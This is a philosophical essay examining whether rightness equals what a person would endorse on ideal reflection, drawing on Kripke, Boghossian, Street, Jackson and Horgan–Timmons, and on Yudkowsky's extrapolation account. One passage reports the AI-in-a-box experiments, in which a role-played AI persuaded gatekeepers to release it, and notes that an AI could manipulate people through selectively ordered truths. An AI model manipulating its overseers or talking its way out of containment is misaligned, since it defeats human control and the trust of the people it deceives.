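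The test may also be too easy to pass. Wright wanted to apply it to our knowledge of our own intentions. You normally intend to go to Paris if and only if you believe that you do, but people sometimes deceive themselves. He couldn't just add the condition that you aren't deceiving yourself, because that would be another way of requiring you to be right. So he settled for the weaker claim that, for any particular person, we may assume the equivalence holds unless we have evidence against it. A defender of the reflective account could retreat in the same way and say that we should trust Mary's reflection unless something suggests that it has gone wrong. That is sensible advice, but someone who thinks reflection only tracks rightness could give it too.

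### The missing explanation

The philosopher Mark Johnston argued that equivalences like Wright's would deprive us of explanations we ordinarily accept. If John looks at a tomato and believes it is red, we can say he believes this *because* the tomato is red. Light bounces off the tomato into his eyes, and he forms the belief.

Suppose that "The tomato is red" is equivalent, a priori, to "Anyone who saw the tomato in good conditions would believe that it was red". Johnston assumes that we can replace a claim in an explanation with one that is equivalent in this way. We would then have to say that John believes the tomato is red because anyone who saw it in good conditions, as he did, would believe that it was red. This no longer tells us what caused his belief, just as we don't learn why a pill sends people to sleep by being told that it is the sort of pill that does so. The encyclopedia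 article *Response-Dependence Theories* attributes the problem to treating redness as a disposition to look red, because looking red is then a manifestation of the disposition rather than an effect of it.

Some concepts can be response-dependent without our losing an explanation. Saying that old milk nauseates you because it is nauseating doesn't explain much anyway. So Johnston can allow that "nauseating" is response-dependent while denying that "red" is.

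Miller (1995) observes in *Objectivity Disfigured* that the argument would also apply to Euthyphro's account of piety. We can easily adapt it to the reflective account of rightness. Suppose a slaveholder thinks hard about what she is doing and comes to believe that slavery is wrong. We might say that she came to believe this because slavery *is* wrong. But if "wrong" just means "what she would condemn on reflection", we seem to be saying that she condemned slavery on reflection because she would condemn it on reflection.

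Someone could doubt the original explanation, that the slaveholder changed her mind because slavery is wrong. A red tomato affects John's eyes, but it is less clear that the wrongness of slavery affects anyone. Perhaps she changed her mind because she noticed how much the people she enslaved were suffering, and the wrongness of slavery adds nothing to that explanation.

Yudkowsky isn't in a good position to make that reply, because he compares moral thinking to arithmetic. A working calculator displays 1,957 because 19 × 103 is 1,957. Numbers don't physically act on its circuits, but we do explain the display by saying that the calculator multiplies and that 1,957 is the correct answer. If the slaveholder's brain was likewise carrying out the computation R, R's output on slavery helps explain her verdict. It would be odd to reverse the explanation and say that 19 × 103 is 1,957 because a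 working calculator would display it.

He could instead question Johnston's assumption that equivalent claims are interchangeable in explanations. If a piece of string is as long as one side of an equilateral triangle, it is also as long as each of the others, because the sides are equal. The equality of the angles seems a worse explanation, although we can prove that a triangle has equal angles if and only if it has equal sides. So perhaps R and E can agree by meaning although only one of them explains what people come to believe. That would protect the claim of analytic identity from Johnston's argument, but he would have to admit that we can't learn from the identity whether endorsement makes acts right.

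Bradley (2011), in *Functionalist response-dependence avoids missing explanations*, offers another way to avoid Johnston's argument. He accepts that it defeats response-dependence as philosophers usually formulate it, and he recommends a change like the one from behaviourism to functionalism in the philosophy of mind. Behaviourists said that being in pain is being disposed to do things like wince and groan. Functionalists said that pain is an inner state that plays a certain role, which includes causing people to wince and groan. They could therefore explain a wince by saying that pain caused it.

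We might give a similar account of colour, on which being red is having some property that makes things look red in good conditions. The tomato's surface has such a property, and the property can cause John's belief. For morality, we could say that an act is right if it has whatever feature would lead Mary to endorse it on reflection. If that feature is that the act produces the most pleasure, then she endorses sharing her chocolates because of the pleasure it produces, and the explanation is complete. But her endorsement then only helps to identify the feature. This is close to the view that Chappell attributed to Yudkowsky, on which our idealised desires determine what "right" refers to, but "right" does not refer to those desires.

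Johnston's further objection to Wright doesn't depend on causes. The belief that an act is right can't determine whether the act is right unless the belief already has some content. But if it has content, there already seems to be something that would make it true. Robin Hanson's question to Yudkowsky is much the same. The objection is serious if endorsing an act means believing that it is right, but it doesn't apply if endorsing means approving of the act in some other way.

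### Is there anything to check against?

These objections are easier to state for water, pi and tomatoes than for morality, because we know a good deal about those things apart from anyone's judgement. A chemist can test Bob's liquid, and a mathematician can check the extrapolated digit. It is less clear how anyone could check a claim that Mary has reflected perfectly and is still wrong.

There may still be something to check our moral judgements against. In 1700, nobody knew that water was H2O, and people could specify it only by how it looked, tasted and behaved, but what water was didn't depend on their opinions. They could point at a river, and chemists could later find out what was in it. We can point at acts that seem clearly right, such as pulling a child off the tracks, but we have no similar way to find out what those acts have in common and use it to correct our judgements about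 other acts, so we mostly rely on further moral judgements to correct them.

Constructivists think the procedure for finding out what is right must also determine what is right. Constructivism here is the view that there are truths about what we should do, and that they depend on what follows from the point of view of people who already value things. Rawls held a limited version of it. He asked what principles of justice people would agree to if they didn't know their own wealth, talents or religion, and he treated those principles as just. But he assumed from the start that people are free and equal, so he wasn't trying to derive all values from the procedure.

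In *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008), the philosopher Sharon Street says that something is a reason for you if the judgement that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of your other judgements about reasons. You can examine any one of your values by relying on others. If you try to step back from all of them at once, you have no standard for deciding whether any of them is correct, and Street thinks this is because there isn't one.

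Her view still allows people to be wrong about their reasons. Suppose a woman wants above all to be a good parent and believes she has no reason to stop drinking. If her drinking is harming her children, she does have a reason, whether or not she ever realises it. Street argues that this is part of what it is to value something. Someone who claimed to value her children's welfare, and knew she had to stop drinking to protect it, but saw no reason at all to stop, wouldn't really value it.

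In *What Is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?* (2010), Street adds that constructivists shouldn't put too much weight on procedures. She thinks a procedure is a useful way to work out what follows from someone's standpoint, but that the standpoint is what matters. She can therefore agree with Sawin and Wei Dai that being right is not the same as being the output of a procedure. In the restaurant example, the best choice likewise depends on Wei Dai's tastes but not on anybody's calculation. Yet she denies that there is any standard beyond what people value, so she isn't conceding that reflection tracks something independent of us.

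Street's view therefore fits much of what Yudkowsky wants better than the claim that rightness *is* the result of extrapolation, but her view still differs from his. If the arguments that would lead Mary to value everyone's pleasure work by showing her that she was committed to this all along, Street can say that Mary already had a reason to share her chocolates. If they simply cause Mary to acquire a new value, it is hard to see how that value followed from her old standpoint. Yudkowsky would count the change in either case, as long as it came about through what he regards as an argument.

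In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Street also argues directly against a separate standard. She points out that natural selection has strongly influenced what we value. We tend to care about our children, for instance, because ancestors who cared about theirs left more descendants. If there were moral truths independent of everything we value, evolution would have pushed us towards them only by a remarkable coincidence. Biologists can explain why caring for children helped people to have descendants without mentioning moral truth, which counts against the reply that our ancestors survived *because* they could detect these truths.

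The argument is powerful against a standard that has nothing to do with us, but much weaker against a reductionist who says that our evolved minds determine which function we mean by "right". It would be no coincidence if that function gave weight to children's lives, because otherwise we wouldn't have meant it. Even though our minds determine which function we mean, we could still make mistakes about its output that no amount of reflection would correct. The man on the beach who counts heart-shaped grains twice may be an example, if he means the same by "number" as everyone else.

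### What the critics can believe instead

Sawin thought that "ought" claims can't be reduced to claims about what is the case. He defended this by imagining people who reject other kinds of claim as Muehlhauser rejected irreducible "ought" claims. One accepts only claims about what he can see, and so can't understand what you mean when you say there is no chocolate cake at the centre of the sun. Another accepts claims about the past but wants you to explain what "will" means without talking about the future. Sawin's point is that we can make sense of some kinds of claim without translating them into other kinds.

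That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks irreducible claims must be nonsense, but it gives us little reason to think any of them are true. A missing cake is an ordinary physical matter, even if nobody can go and look. When Wei Dai suggested in the comments that some uses of "should" might not reduce to physics or mathematics, Muehlhauser asked what else they could be about, and offered fiction and magic as candidates.

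Sawin and Muehlhauser disagreed less than Sawin's post suggests. After they talked on the phone, Muehlhauser described a robot that has some basic moral beliefs and purely logical rules for deriving others from them. The rules connect moral concepts only to each other, so the robot's "ought" doesn't translate into a description of its surroundings, even though nothing inside the robot is magical. Muehlhauser was happy to let Sawin use "ought" for what these rules process, but he also wanted to allow uses that refer to things like pleasure. The example shows how a physical machine could use an irreducible concept, but not what would make its basic moral beliefs correct.

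Wei Dai was less committed. He thought that "If you want to accomplish X, you ought to do Y" could probably be turned into mathematics, given a correct theory of how to make decisions. He said that some other uses of "ought" might not mean anything. He could still deny that they mean "what I would endorse on reflection", just as we can deny that a nonsense word means "teapot" without proposing another meaning for it.

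A critic can also remain a complete reductionist. She could say that "right" stands for a function that adds up everyone's pleasure, or for one that also gives weight to fairness, and that people's judgments usually get closer to its outputs when they learn more and think harder. She would agree with Yudkowsky that R is a fixed computation and that we should normally trust our reflection over our first impressions. But she would need to explain why reflection is reliable, and what makes Mary's word "right" refer to this function rather than the one Mary would settle on.

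## What makes a function the one a person means by "right"?

If Mary can be wrong even after perfect reflection, her word "right" must stand for some function other than the one she would settle on, and something must determine which function that is. When Yudkowsky's readers discussed this question in 2008, one answered that a person means by "right" whatever computation her brain is performing when she tries to work out what she should do.

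That can't be the whole answer, because brains make mistakes. In *Math is Subjunctively Objective*, another essay from the same summer, Yudkowsky imagines Autrey watching two sheep and then three sheep come back from a field. Neutrinos hit Autrey's brain, and Autrey believes there are six sheep in the fold, though there are still only five. Autrey's brain took in two and three and produced six. If Autrey means by "plus" whatever function Autrey's brain computes, then six was the correct answer and the neutrinos caused no error. Anyone who says that R is the function a brain computes therefore has to separate the function from the brain's errors in computing it.

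### Addition and quaddition

Saul Kripke showed how hard this is in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), using nothing more complicated than addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out his argument. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and somebody asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, *quus*:

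x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

So 20 quus 30 is 50, but 68 quus 57 is 5. Every sum you have ever done fits both plus and quus. The sceptic says that if you want to go on using "plus" as you always have, you should answer 5 when asked for 68 plus 57.

Kripke calls this suggestion "absolutely wild". But if it is false, some fact about you must make it false, and it is surprisingly hard to say which. The sceptic lets you remember everything you have ever done or thought, so bad memory isn't the problem. You might say that you learned a rule to put two heaps of marbles together and count the result. The sceptic can reply that by "count" you meant *quount*, which is the same as counting unless one of the original heaps had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5.

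Another reply to the sceptic is that addition is simpler than quaddition. Kripke answers that simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses about a fact, but the sceptic is asking what the fact is. In 1983 the philosopher David Lewis gave simplicity a larger role. He thought that some functions and properties are more natural than others, and that their naturalness is part of what makes our words stand for them. That would explain why we mean addition rather than quaddition by "plus", and why the man on the beach who counts heart-shaped grains twice still means ordinary counting.

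The same problem arises for moral words. Suppose Mary has always judged acts by the total pleasure they produce, and has never considered an act that affects more than a billion people. Her judgements fit a function that adds up everyone's pleasure. They also fit one that does this only for acts affecting up to a billion people, and for larger acts recommends whatever some emperor says. Nobody takes the second function seriously, but more plausible examples are easy to find. Her past judgements might fit two functions that give different weights to an animal's pain, and neither seems obviously how she was going to continue, whereas one answer does for 68 + 57.

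Lewis's suggestion would help Mary too, but her word "right" might then stand for a simpler function than the one she would settle on after reflection.

### What she would have said

Most people's first reply to Kripke is that you would have said 125 if anyone had asked you earlier. You had a *disposition* to give the sum, just as a glass can be fragile even if it never breaks. The same reply in Mary's case is that the function she means depends on what she would say about cases she hasn't met. This already brings the computational account close to reflective endorsement.

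Kripke objects that our dispositions don't cover every sum. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so you have no disposition to add them. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for those numbers.

People are also disposed to make mistakes. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, uses the example of a cow that looks so much like a horse on a dark night that you would call it one. If "horse" stood for everything you are disposed to call a horse, it would mean something like "horse, or horsey-looking cow in the dark", and you would have been right about the cow. Asking other people doesn't solve this because, as Boghossian points out, a cow that fools you would also fool 17,000 people just like you.

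Kripke adds that a disposition is a fact about what you *will* say, whereas if you mean addition by "plus", that has consequences for what you *should* say. If this "should" were moral, explaining what "right" stands for by what people mean would be circular. But it could be conditional, so that you should say 125 if you want to use "plus" as you did before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Kripke said in a 2021 seminar that he meant only the conditional kind.

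The obvious repair is to idealise and say that you would give the sum of any two numbers if you had unlimited time and memory and never made mistakes. Kripke thought this was science fiction, since nobody knows what you would do if your brain were given enough extra matter. Boghossian thinks this objection is unfair. We know that the volume of an ideal gas would vary inversely with its pressure, even though we don't know everything else that would be true of such a gas. According to *Semantic Dispositionalism, Idealization, and Ceteris Paribus Clauses*, most of Kripke's opponents reply in this way, arguing that his objection would also count against much respectable science.

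Some idealisations are plainly illegitimate, though. A tortoise would overtake a hare if it were much bigger and faster, but this doesn't show that tortoises can overtake hares. Boghossian admits that we have no systematic account of which idealisations are allowed. We would need one to judge the case of Mary, whose extrapolated self has heard every argument and can follow proofs that would take a human a million years to read. We might learn from this self what Mary is really like, or we might learn about a mind as different from hers as the enormous tortoise is from an ordinary one.

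### Conditions without mistakes

Someone with unlimited memory and time could still mistake a cow for a horse. A defender of dispositions could reply that "horse" stands for whatever you would call a horse under *optimal conditions*, in which you couldn't be mistaken. But as with Wright's test, it is hard to describe these conditions without assuming what we were trying to explain, here the meaning of "horse".

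Boghossian argues that nobody could specify the optimal conditions, at least in purely physical terms. Suppose Neil sees a currawong, an Australian bird, and thinks it is a magpie. He might believe that magpies look like that, that there are only magpies in the area, or that the Pope is always right and has declared this bird a magpie. Given suitable background beliefs, almost anything could make him think he was seeing a magpie. The optimal conditions have to exclude every set of beliefs that would mislead him, and there is no end to these. To exclude them in physical terms, we would have to know which brain states are beliefs about magpies or popes, and that would require the theory of meaning that dispositions were supposed to give us.

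How much this matters for "right" depends on how much we are trying to explain. Boghossian's opponents want to explain all meaning without mentioning meaning or belief. The reflective account can take for granted that Mary has beliefs about pain and promises, and require only that her non-moral beliefs be true. That rules out the belief that slaves don't feel pain. But suppose she also believes that whatever Emperor Ming commands is right. She might then approve of anything. We can't remove this belief just by correcting her non-moral beliefs, since she may know exactly who Ming is and what he commands. To call it a mistake, we would already have to know that she doesn't use "right" to mean "commanded by Ming", but the account was supposed to tell us what she means by "right".

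If some of Ming's commands horrify Mary, her other judgements will probably undermine her faith in him eventually. But a different Mary might trust Ming and get over her horror. We can't tell which of these changes corrects an error just from knowing that both could happen.

Kripke's sceptic concluded that there are no facts about what people mean. Boghossian did not go that far. In a later chapter, he says the lesson of his 1989 paper is that such facts resist reduction to natural ones. Alan Weir is more hopeful, and in a symposium with Miller he tries to restore the credibility of explaining meaning by dispositions. A reductionist about morality doesn't have to wait for this dispute to be settled, because she can count what Mary means as a psychological fact and leave it to others whether psychology reduces to physics. Yudkowsky has less freedom to do this, since he wants an AI to find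 out what a person means by examining her brain.

### When a calculator malfunctions

In *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics*, Yudkowsky describes a calculator that displays 1,959 after a cosmic ray hits it. The calculator still computes some function perfectly well, but not the one its owner thought it did. He explains the error as a departure from somebody's model of the calculator, or from the question somebody had in mind.

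This is convincing about calculators because the question is in the mind of someone outside the machine. The engineer who built it and the customer who bought it both meant it to multiply. But Mary's question is in the same brain that might be malfunctioning. We can say that she errs when her answer is not the correct one for the question she had in mind, but Kripke's sceptic is asking which question that was.

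One commenter pointed out that people design calculators to answer mathematical questions, whereas natural selection shaped humans only to make more copies of their genes. Some philosophers do explain error in terms of evolution, taking optimal conditions to be those in which our minds work as natural selection shaped them to. This might explain why mistaking a cow for a horse is a malfunction. It is much less attractive as a theory of moral error, because it might imply that a woman who gives up having children to look after strangers has misunderstood her own word "right".

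Yudkowsky's essay also describes a disagreement between Bob and Sally, who want to disarm a bomb and consult an abstract procedure called "Enamuh". Bob says its output is to cut the blue wire, and Sally says the brown one. One of them may have misapplied the rules or be wrong about how the bomb is wired. Or they may be using the same name for two different procedures, Enamuh_Bob and Enamuh_Sally.

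Richard Chappell asked in the comments what would make one of these explanations true and another false. When someone replied that it depends on the computation in each person's brain, he said that this only raised the same question about the computation. The physical facts about a brain fit many different functions, depending on which details we abstract from and which events we idealise away. We can describe the damaged calculator as multiplying badly, or as flawlessly computing a function that equals multiplication except on the afternoon of the cosmic ray.

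A third commenter thought that this was true of everything and no special threat to morality, since engineers never have a perfect model of the world either, and their bridges stay up. But an engineer can usually build a bridge that would stand on any of the models she takes seriously. An AI choosing what to do with a galaxy can't satisfy two functions that agree about ordinary acts but differ about the galaxy. The engineer can also load the bridge to find out which model is better, while nobody has described a similar test for which function Mary means.

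It may not even be clear which part of the brain's activity to examine. Another commenter suggested that an evaluation is moral if you would keep it no matter what the person acting was disposed to approve of. For example, you would still condemn murder by someone who had taken the murder pill. He compared the brain to a program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on by repeatedly adding 1. Some of those numbers are prime, and we might have good reasons to be interested in the primes, but no part of the program checks for them. Similarly, some of a person's preferences could be moral in his sense even if no part of her brain specifically computes morality.

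### The stubborn reasoner

A reader named jsalvati proposed a way to tell a mistake from a difference in meaning. If Bob is miscalculating, someone can show him his error and he will correct it. If he and Sally mean different things by "right", no amount of explanation will make them agree, and they will be enemies.

Chappell replied that Bob might accept any of several corrections and then stick with whichever he heard first, which raises separate problems about reflection. He also replied that jsalvati's test makes it impossible to be stubbornly wrong. Suppose Bob believes that everyone's pain matters equally, and also that nobody need care about the pain of people in the next valley. Sally points out the conflict, but nothing she could say would change his mind. By that test, Bob isn't making a mistake, because the contradiction is part of his morality and he is computing it correctly.

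Yudkowsky can answer this as long as Bob's stubbornness would disappear under better conditions. Bob may be proud or tired, or unable to keep both beliefs in mind at once. E depends on what he would think after idealised reflection, not on what Sally can get him to admit now. If he would give up one of the beliefs after that reflection, he is wrong now.

The objection returns if Bob would keep both beliefs even then. R is a function, so it can't classify ignoring the people in the next valley as both permissible and impermissible. At most one of Bob's beliefs matches R, and his reflection doesn't determine which. We could stipulate that idealised people never contradict themselves, but Bob could become consistent by giving up either belief. Either something besides his reflection determines what he means by "right", or he doesn't mean anything definite by it when he talks about the next valley.

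### Fixing what the word refers to

Even if these difficulties have an answer and Mary's idealised reflection picks out a single function, we still have to decide how her reflection is connected to what she means by "right". In the 2011 debate about what Yudkowsky's theory was, Chappell used his distinction between what a word refers to and what determines its reference to read the theory as having two levels. At the first level, "right" means roughly "promotes X, Y and Z", where these are things like happiness and survival. At the second, the word means this because the speaker values X, Y and Z, or would value them under some suitable idealisation.

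The metre used to work like this. From 1889 to 1960, its standard was a metal bar kept near Paris, and Kripke used the metre as an example of reference-fixing in *Naming and Necessity*. Suppose we use a certain bar, at a certain moment, to fix which length "one metre" names. If someone had heated the bar at that moment, it would have been longer than a metre, because "one metre" names the length the bar actually had. The bar explains why we describe a certain mountain as 3,000 metres high, but we need geology to explain why the mountain is that high.

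Reflection could have the same relation to rightness. Let *m* be the mind Mary actually has, and let F(*m*) be the function she would settle on if she reflected from there. On the two-level reading, her word "right" names that function, so R = F(*m*). Now let E*ₘ* give the verdicts that she would reach by reflecting from *m*, about any act *a* in any situation *s*, including situations in which her own mind is different. These verdicts are just what F(*m*) returns. So for every *a* and *s*:

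R(*a*, *s*) = F(*m*)(*a*, *s*) = E*ₘ*(*a*, *s*)

R and E therefore agree in every possible case, including those in which Mary takes the murder pill.

This derivation doesn't show what makes an act right. Sharing the chocolates could still be right because of the pleasure it produces. The same derivation would establish agreement just as easily for a person whose reflection led her to value justice, or paperclips.

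Some of Yudkowsky's readers understood him this way. One suggested in 2008 that to say someone should do something is to say that it solves a certain problem, and that "right" rigidly designates this problem, which people share because they share the machinery that defines it. Becoming better informed would bring people closer to the solution, but "wanting-it-when-informed is not what makes that solution moral". On this reading, reflection is a way of tracking rightness. Someone replied by asking how this would apply to a psychopath who will never accept that he shouldn't kill. We can say that he shouldn't even when we know that he doesn't share our machinery.

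Yudkowsky has resisted the comparison with rigid designation. In *By Which It May Be Judged*, he says that somebody who thinks of Euclidean geometry when you say "numbers" hasn't said anything false and is just attaching the sound to a different logical object. He doesn't think words have an intrinsic power to refer. But Kripke doesn't need them to have one, since a rigid word could have meant something else. For example, "water" could have been our word for sand. So Yudkowsky's remark is compatible with the two-level reading.

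### Can your deepest values be wrong?

Anyone who knew that the bar's length at a certain moment fixed the metre could know, without measuring it, that the bar was one metre long at that moment. Similarly, if Mary knows that her reflection fixes what "right" stands for, she can know in advance that whatever she would value after ideal reflection is right, even if she has no idea what that is. Chappell thought this was a serious fault in the theory, because it seemed to him that we can sensibly doubt whether even our deepest values are correct.

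Others in the discussion replied that we are bad at knowing our own values, so there is plenty of room for error. One of them said that Chappell had left out Yudkowsky's idea of a computation: if "right" names a long process of revising our intuitions, nobody can foresee everything it will lead to. Chappell answered that this allows for more mistakes of the same kind but doesn't introduce a new kind, because a person who knew her own mind completely and could follow every step of the computation still couldn't be wrong about what is right. The participant who had raised the point about computation admitted doubting whether CEV was on the right track, and thought the theory might have to be weakened a great deal to allow for this.

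Chappell also objected to giving preferences any role in fixing what "right" refers to, because he thinks morality is a standard outside us. Someone replied that no such standard is available, since information about morality exists only in minds like ours, and many possible minds don't contain it. Chappell said that this gives us no reason to prefer Yudkowsky's theory to an *error theory*, which holds that moral words are meant to describe an independent standard but that no such standard exists. If he is right about what moral words are meant to describe, the reductionist has found a function that we care about a great deal, but "right" doesn't refer to it.

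### Jackson's network

The two-level reading makes the function depend on one person's reflection. Frank Jackson's *moral functionalism*, which he developed with Philip Pettit and set out at length in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), starts instead from beliefs that people share. These include beliefs about kinds of act (torturing someone for fun is wrong), about how moral ideas are connected (if you have a right to something, others shouldn't take it from you), and about how moral judgement is connected with action (people who judge that they ought to do something are usually inclined to do it). Jackson calls this network of beliefs *folk morality* and thinks that moral words get their meaning from their places in it.

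We can define "wrong" using "right" and "fair" and then define those using "wrong", despite the apparent circularity, because we can find several unknowns at once if we have enough connections between them. Given x + y = 10 and x − y = 4, we can work out that x is 7 and y is 3, although neither equation alone is enough to find x. Jackson proposes to treat "right", "wrong", "fair" and other moral terms as unknowns in a very long list of statements that connect them. Rightness is then whatever property fits the place of "right" in the list.

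Our present list contains contradictions, and people argue about much of it. So Jackson uses *mature* folk morality, the network we would have after a great deal of criticism and debate. This makes his theory much like Yudkowsky's, since both depend on where reflection would take people's current beliefs. But for Jackson the reflection that matters is the community's, and an individual gets her moral words from the community's network. Bob can be stubbornly wrong about the next valley because ignoring the people there is wrong according to the mature network, and he is using the same word as everyone else.

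Mary can be wrong too. If people in general would conclude that it is unfair to make a man miserable to amuse a crowd, she is mistaken to approve of it, even though nothing would persuade her. This explains her mistake better than anything in her own reflection could, but it does so by separating R from *her* E. Jackson can identify what is right with what we would together accept after reflection. That is some help to anyone who hopes the two accounts coincide, but not to someone who defines rightness by extrapolating from one person.

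A network of shared beliefs also can't defeat Kripke's sceptic on its own, because people share a finite number of beliefs about a limited range of acts. A function could agree with all of them and still recommend obeying Emperor Ming in cases nobody has thought of. To rule it out, Jackson would have to appeal either to what we would say about those cases, which brings back the problem of idealising our dispositions, or to something like Lewis's naturalness.

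### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a thought experiment about theories on which something in a community's psychology or practice fixes what its moral words refer to. They later applied it to Jackson's theory. Imagine a planet like ours where people speak a language that sounds like English. They use "right" and "wrong" as we do, to give advice, settle arguments and decide how to act, but they feel guilt more readily and sympathy less readily than we do. Suppose that all our moral judgements follow a function that depends only on an act's consequences, while theirs follow one that forbids certain acts whatever the consequences. Suppose also that each community would keep its own function after ideal reflection.

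An explorer from Earth tells her host that it would be right to kill one innocent man to save five. He says it would be wrong. On the two-level reading, she means that the killing is right_Earth and he means that it is wrong_Twin. Both statements are true, and they don't conflict, just as two people don't disagree if one says a bank is a good place for money and the other, meaning a riverbank, says it is a good place for fishing.

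Horgan and Timmons think this description is clearly wrong. If the explorer and her host had been arguing about "water", and their rivers had contained different compounds, they could have learned some chemistry and stopped arguing. But they still seem to disagree about whether to kill the innocent man even after learning which function each community uses.

Yudkowsky could accept that they aren't contradicting each other, as he does with the paperclip machine. This is easy to believe of the machine, which has no interest in whether anything is right. It is harder to believe of the host, who feels guilty when he does what he calls "wrong" and tries to talk others out of it. He could also live on Earth. Chappell imagines Bob, who opposes abortion, and Jane, who supports it, neither of whom would change their mind no matter what they learned. If their words stand for different functions, they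 aren't contradicting each other either.

One of Yudkowsky's defenders replied that people's deeper standards for judging moral questions are probably similar even when their opinions aren't, so most human disagreements are real. That may be so, but then we would have to study Bob's and Jane's brains to find out whether they disagree about abortion, and we seem to know this already from listening to them.

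A better reply for Yudkowsky is that people can be in conflict without contradicting each other. The explorer favors killing the man and the host opposes it. They can't both get their way, so they have something to argue about even if both their statements are true. This explains why the argument is heated, and why chemistry would end a dispute about water but not this one. It doesn't explain the further thought that one of them must be mistaken. Readers who are confident that one of them is mistaken will find the reply inadequate, but others may think it explains everything Horgan and Timmons described.

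We could instead look for something the two communities share that would give their words the same meaning. In a comment under *A Defense of Naive Metaethics*, Wei Dai suggested that some uses of "ought" may not mean anything, and cited his post "What does a calculator mean by '2'?" In a LessWrong exchange that used the same comparison, one participant distinguished the "2" that a calculator displays, whose meaning depends on the process that produced it, from the "2" that somebody types in, whose meaning depends on what the calculator does with it. Similarly, when we make a moral judgement, something in the brain produces the thought that an act is right, and something else responds to the thought, usually by getting us to do the act.

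The explorer and her host produce their moral judgements differently but use them in the same way. If use determines meaning, they mean the same thing by "right" and contradict each other. The other participant doubted that use was enough. If hailstones hit a calculator's buttons at random, the hailstorm doesn't mean anything by "2", although the calculator adds it as usual. Perhaps whatever produces our moral judgements is like the hailstorm. The first participant's view is more plausible for people than for hail, since our judgements respond fairly regularly to things like suffering. But the fact that a judgement moves us to act doesn't tell us which acts deserve that judgement. And if the explorer and her host do mean the same function, they can't both have reached it by reflecting, because they ended with different ones, so R and E differ for at least one of them.

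## Does choosing the conditions of reflection already require knowing what is right?

Whether the explorer and her host would each keep their own function after ideal reflection depends on what we count as reflection. A pill could make them agree, but few people would say they had reached agreement by reflecting. So anyone who wants reflection to fix what "right" means, or just to help us find out what is right, has to say which changes of mind count as reflection.

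In the comments under *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky told Robin Hanson that he approves when a new fact changes his moral beliefs and disapproves when a drug does. Hanson wasn't sure that Yudkowsky did approve of facts changing them, since Yudkowsky would distrust an AI that persuaded him using only true statements. Such an AI could choose which truths to mention, and in what order. Yudkowsky more or less conceded this, saying that he would trust some AIs to give him drugs and wouldn't trust others to tell him true facts.

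Another commenter brought up Yudkowsky's "AI-in-a-box" experiments, in which he played an AI trying to talk someone into releasing it. Two people who had insisted they would keep him in the box let him out. Beforehand they would have thought this a serious moral failure, and afterwards they presumably thought it was right. We can't tell from their change of mind whether he had enlightened or manipulated them.

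Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) describes a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists. You are an altruist, and you learn that it would do the same to you. The novel contains no falsehoods or logical mistakes. If you read it, you will think it opened your eyes, but now you might call it brainwashing. One possible test for brainwashing is whether the influence would have worked whatever its content. For example, you shouldn't let a pattern of pixels convince you of something if it could have convinced you of anything. But the novel could pass this test, because a different novel might not have made you an egoist. Love of your home town does badly on the test, because you would have come to love another town if you had grown up there, yet hardly anyone calls that brainwashing.

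We can't avoid choosing the conditions of reflection by leaving people alone to see what they come to think. One of Yudkowsky's readers remarked that people die if nobody intervenes, but that this doesn't mean they should.

### Building from the starting mind

Toby Ord hoped to keep moral judgement out of the conditions of reflection. He said that by the "best" arguments he meant the most convincing ones, as in the best available scientific theory. But the egoist novel might be the most convincing thing you ever read. Yudkowsky told Hanson that how to construe an ideal of this sort "is itself a moral judgment". Whoever makes that judgement is guessing from the values she already has, and other people can object to her guess on moral grounds.

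It is tempting to hand the decision over to the extrapolation. Let C stand for the conditions under which Mary reflects, and f(C) for the conditions she would recommend after reflecting under C. "Use whatever conditions the extrapolation says we should use" then amounts to:

C = f(C)

A computer can't follow C = f(C) as an instruction, because it needs C to work out f(C) and f(C) to find C. A programmer could instead treat it as an equation and accept any C that satisfies it, but there may be far too many. Perhaps Mary would recommend open debate after years of open debate, scripture after years of reading nothing else, and the murder pill after taking the murder pill. All three would then satisfy the equation and count as right, just as any answer the odd calculator displays counts as right.

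Yudkowsky therefore requires that the extrapolation start from Mary's actual mind and never use anything it hasn't yet defined. The designers could do this by choosing initial conditions, C₀, and describing them without referring to the result. Mary's reflection under C₀ then gives C₁ = f(C₀), her reflection under C₁ gives C₂ = f(C₁), and so on.

A club can work on the same principle. Suppose its 30 founders adopt a rule that two-thirds of the members can change any rule, including that one. It takes 20 of them to replace "two-thirds" with "a majority", and after that it takes 16 to change any rule. At every stage they know which rule is in force. They would have nothing to follow if the rule book defined the rules only as whatever the rules are.

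Defining things in this order removes the circularity from the extrapolation, but somebody still has to choose C₀. Yudkowsky hoped to reduce the number of arbitrary choices, mainly by having the AI search all the orders in which Mary could hear the arguments, instead of picking one, and see how far the results agree. A reader asked what he would include: "Is hitting with an iron rod an argument?" Before the AI can run the search, someone has to tell it which ways of changing Mary's mind to include.

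### Observers who know everything

Roderick Firth proposed one set of such conditions in "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952). On his account, moral claims are about how an ideal observer would react, so an act is right, roughly, if this observer would approve of it. The observer knows all the non-moral facts and can picture them vividly. He has no personal stake and no special attachments, he is consistent, and he is otherwise a normal human being. This description uses no moral words, but Firth arrived at it by looking at which ways of settling moral questions we already regard as rational. For example, the observer has no special attachments because we don't let people judge their own brothers.

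Later *full-information* theories are closer to Yudkowsky's because they start with a particular person and improve what she knows, while Firth's observer is the same for everybody. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt says that a desire is rational if it would survive what he calls cognitive psychotherapy, in which someone repeatedly and vividly pictures the relevant facts. A man who has feared dogs since one bit him might lose his fear after picturing often enough how most dogs behave. Brandt wanted this therapy to work through information alone, with no praise or blame from the therapist. Peter Railton argued in 1986 that a person's good is what she would want for herself if she had full information and made no errors of reasoning. Both philosophers begin with what is good or rational for one person and need further steps to get to morality.

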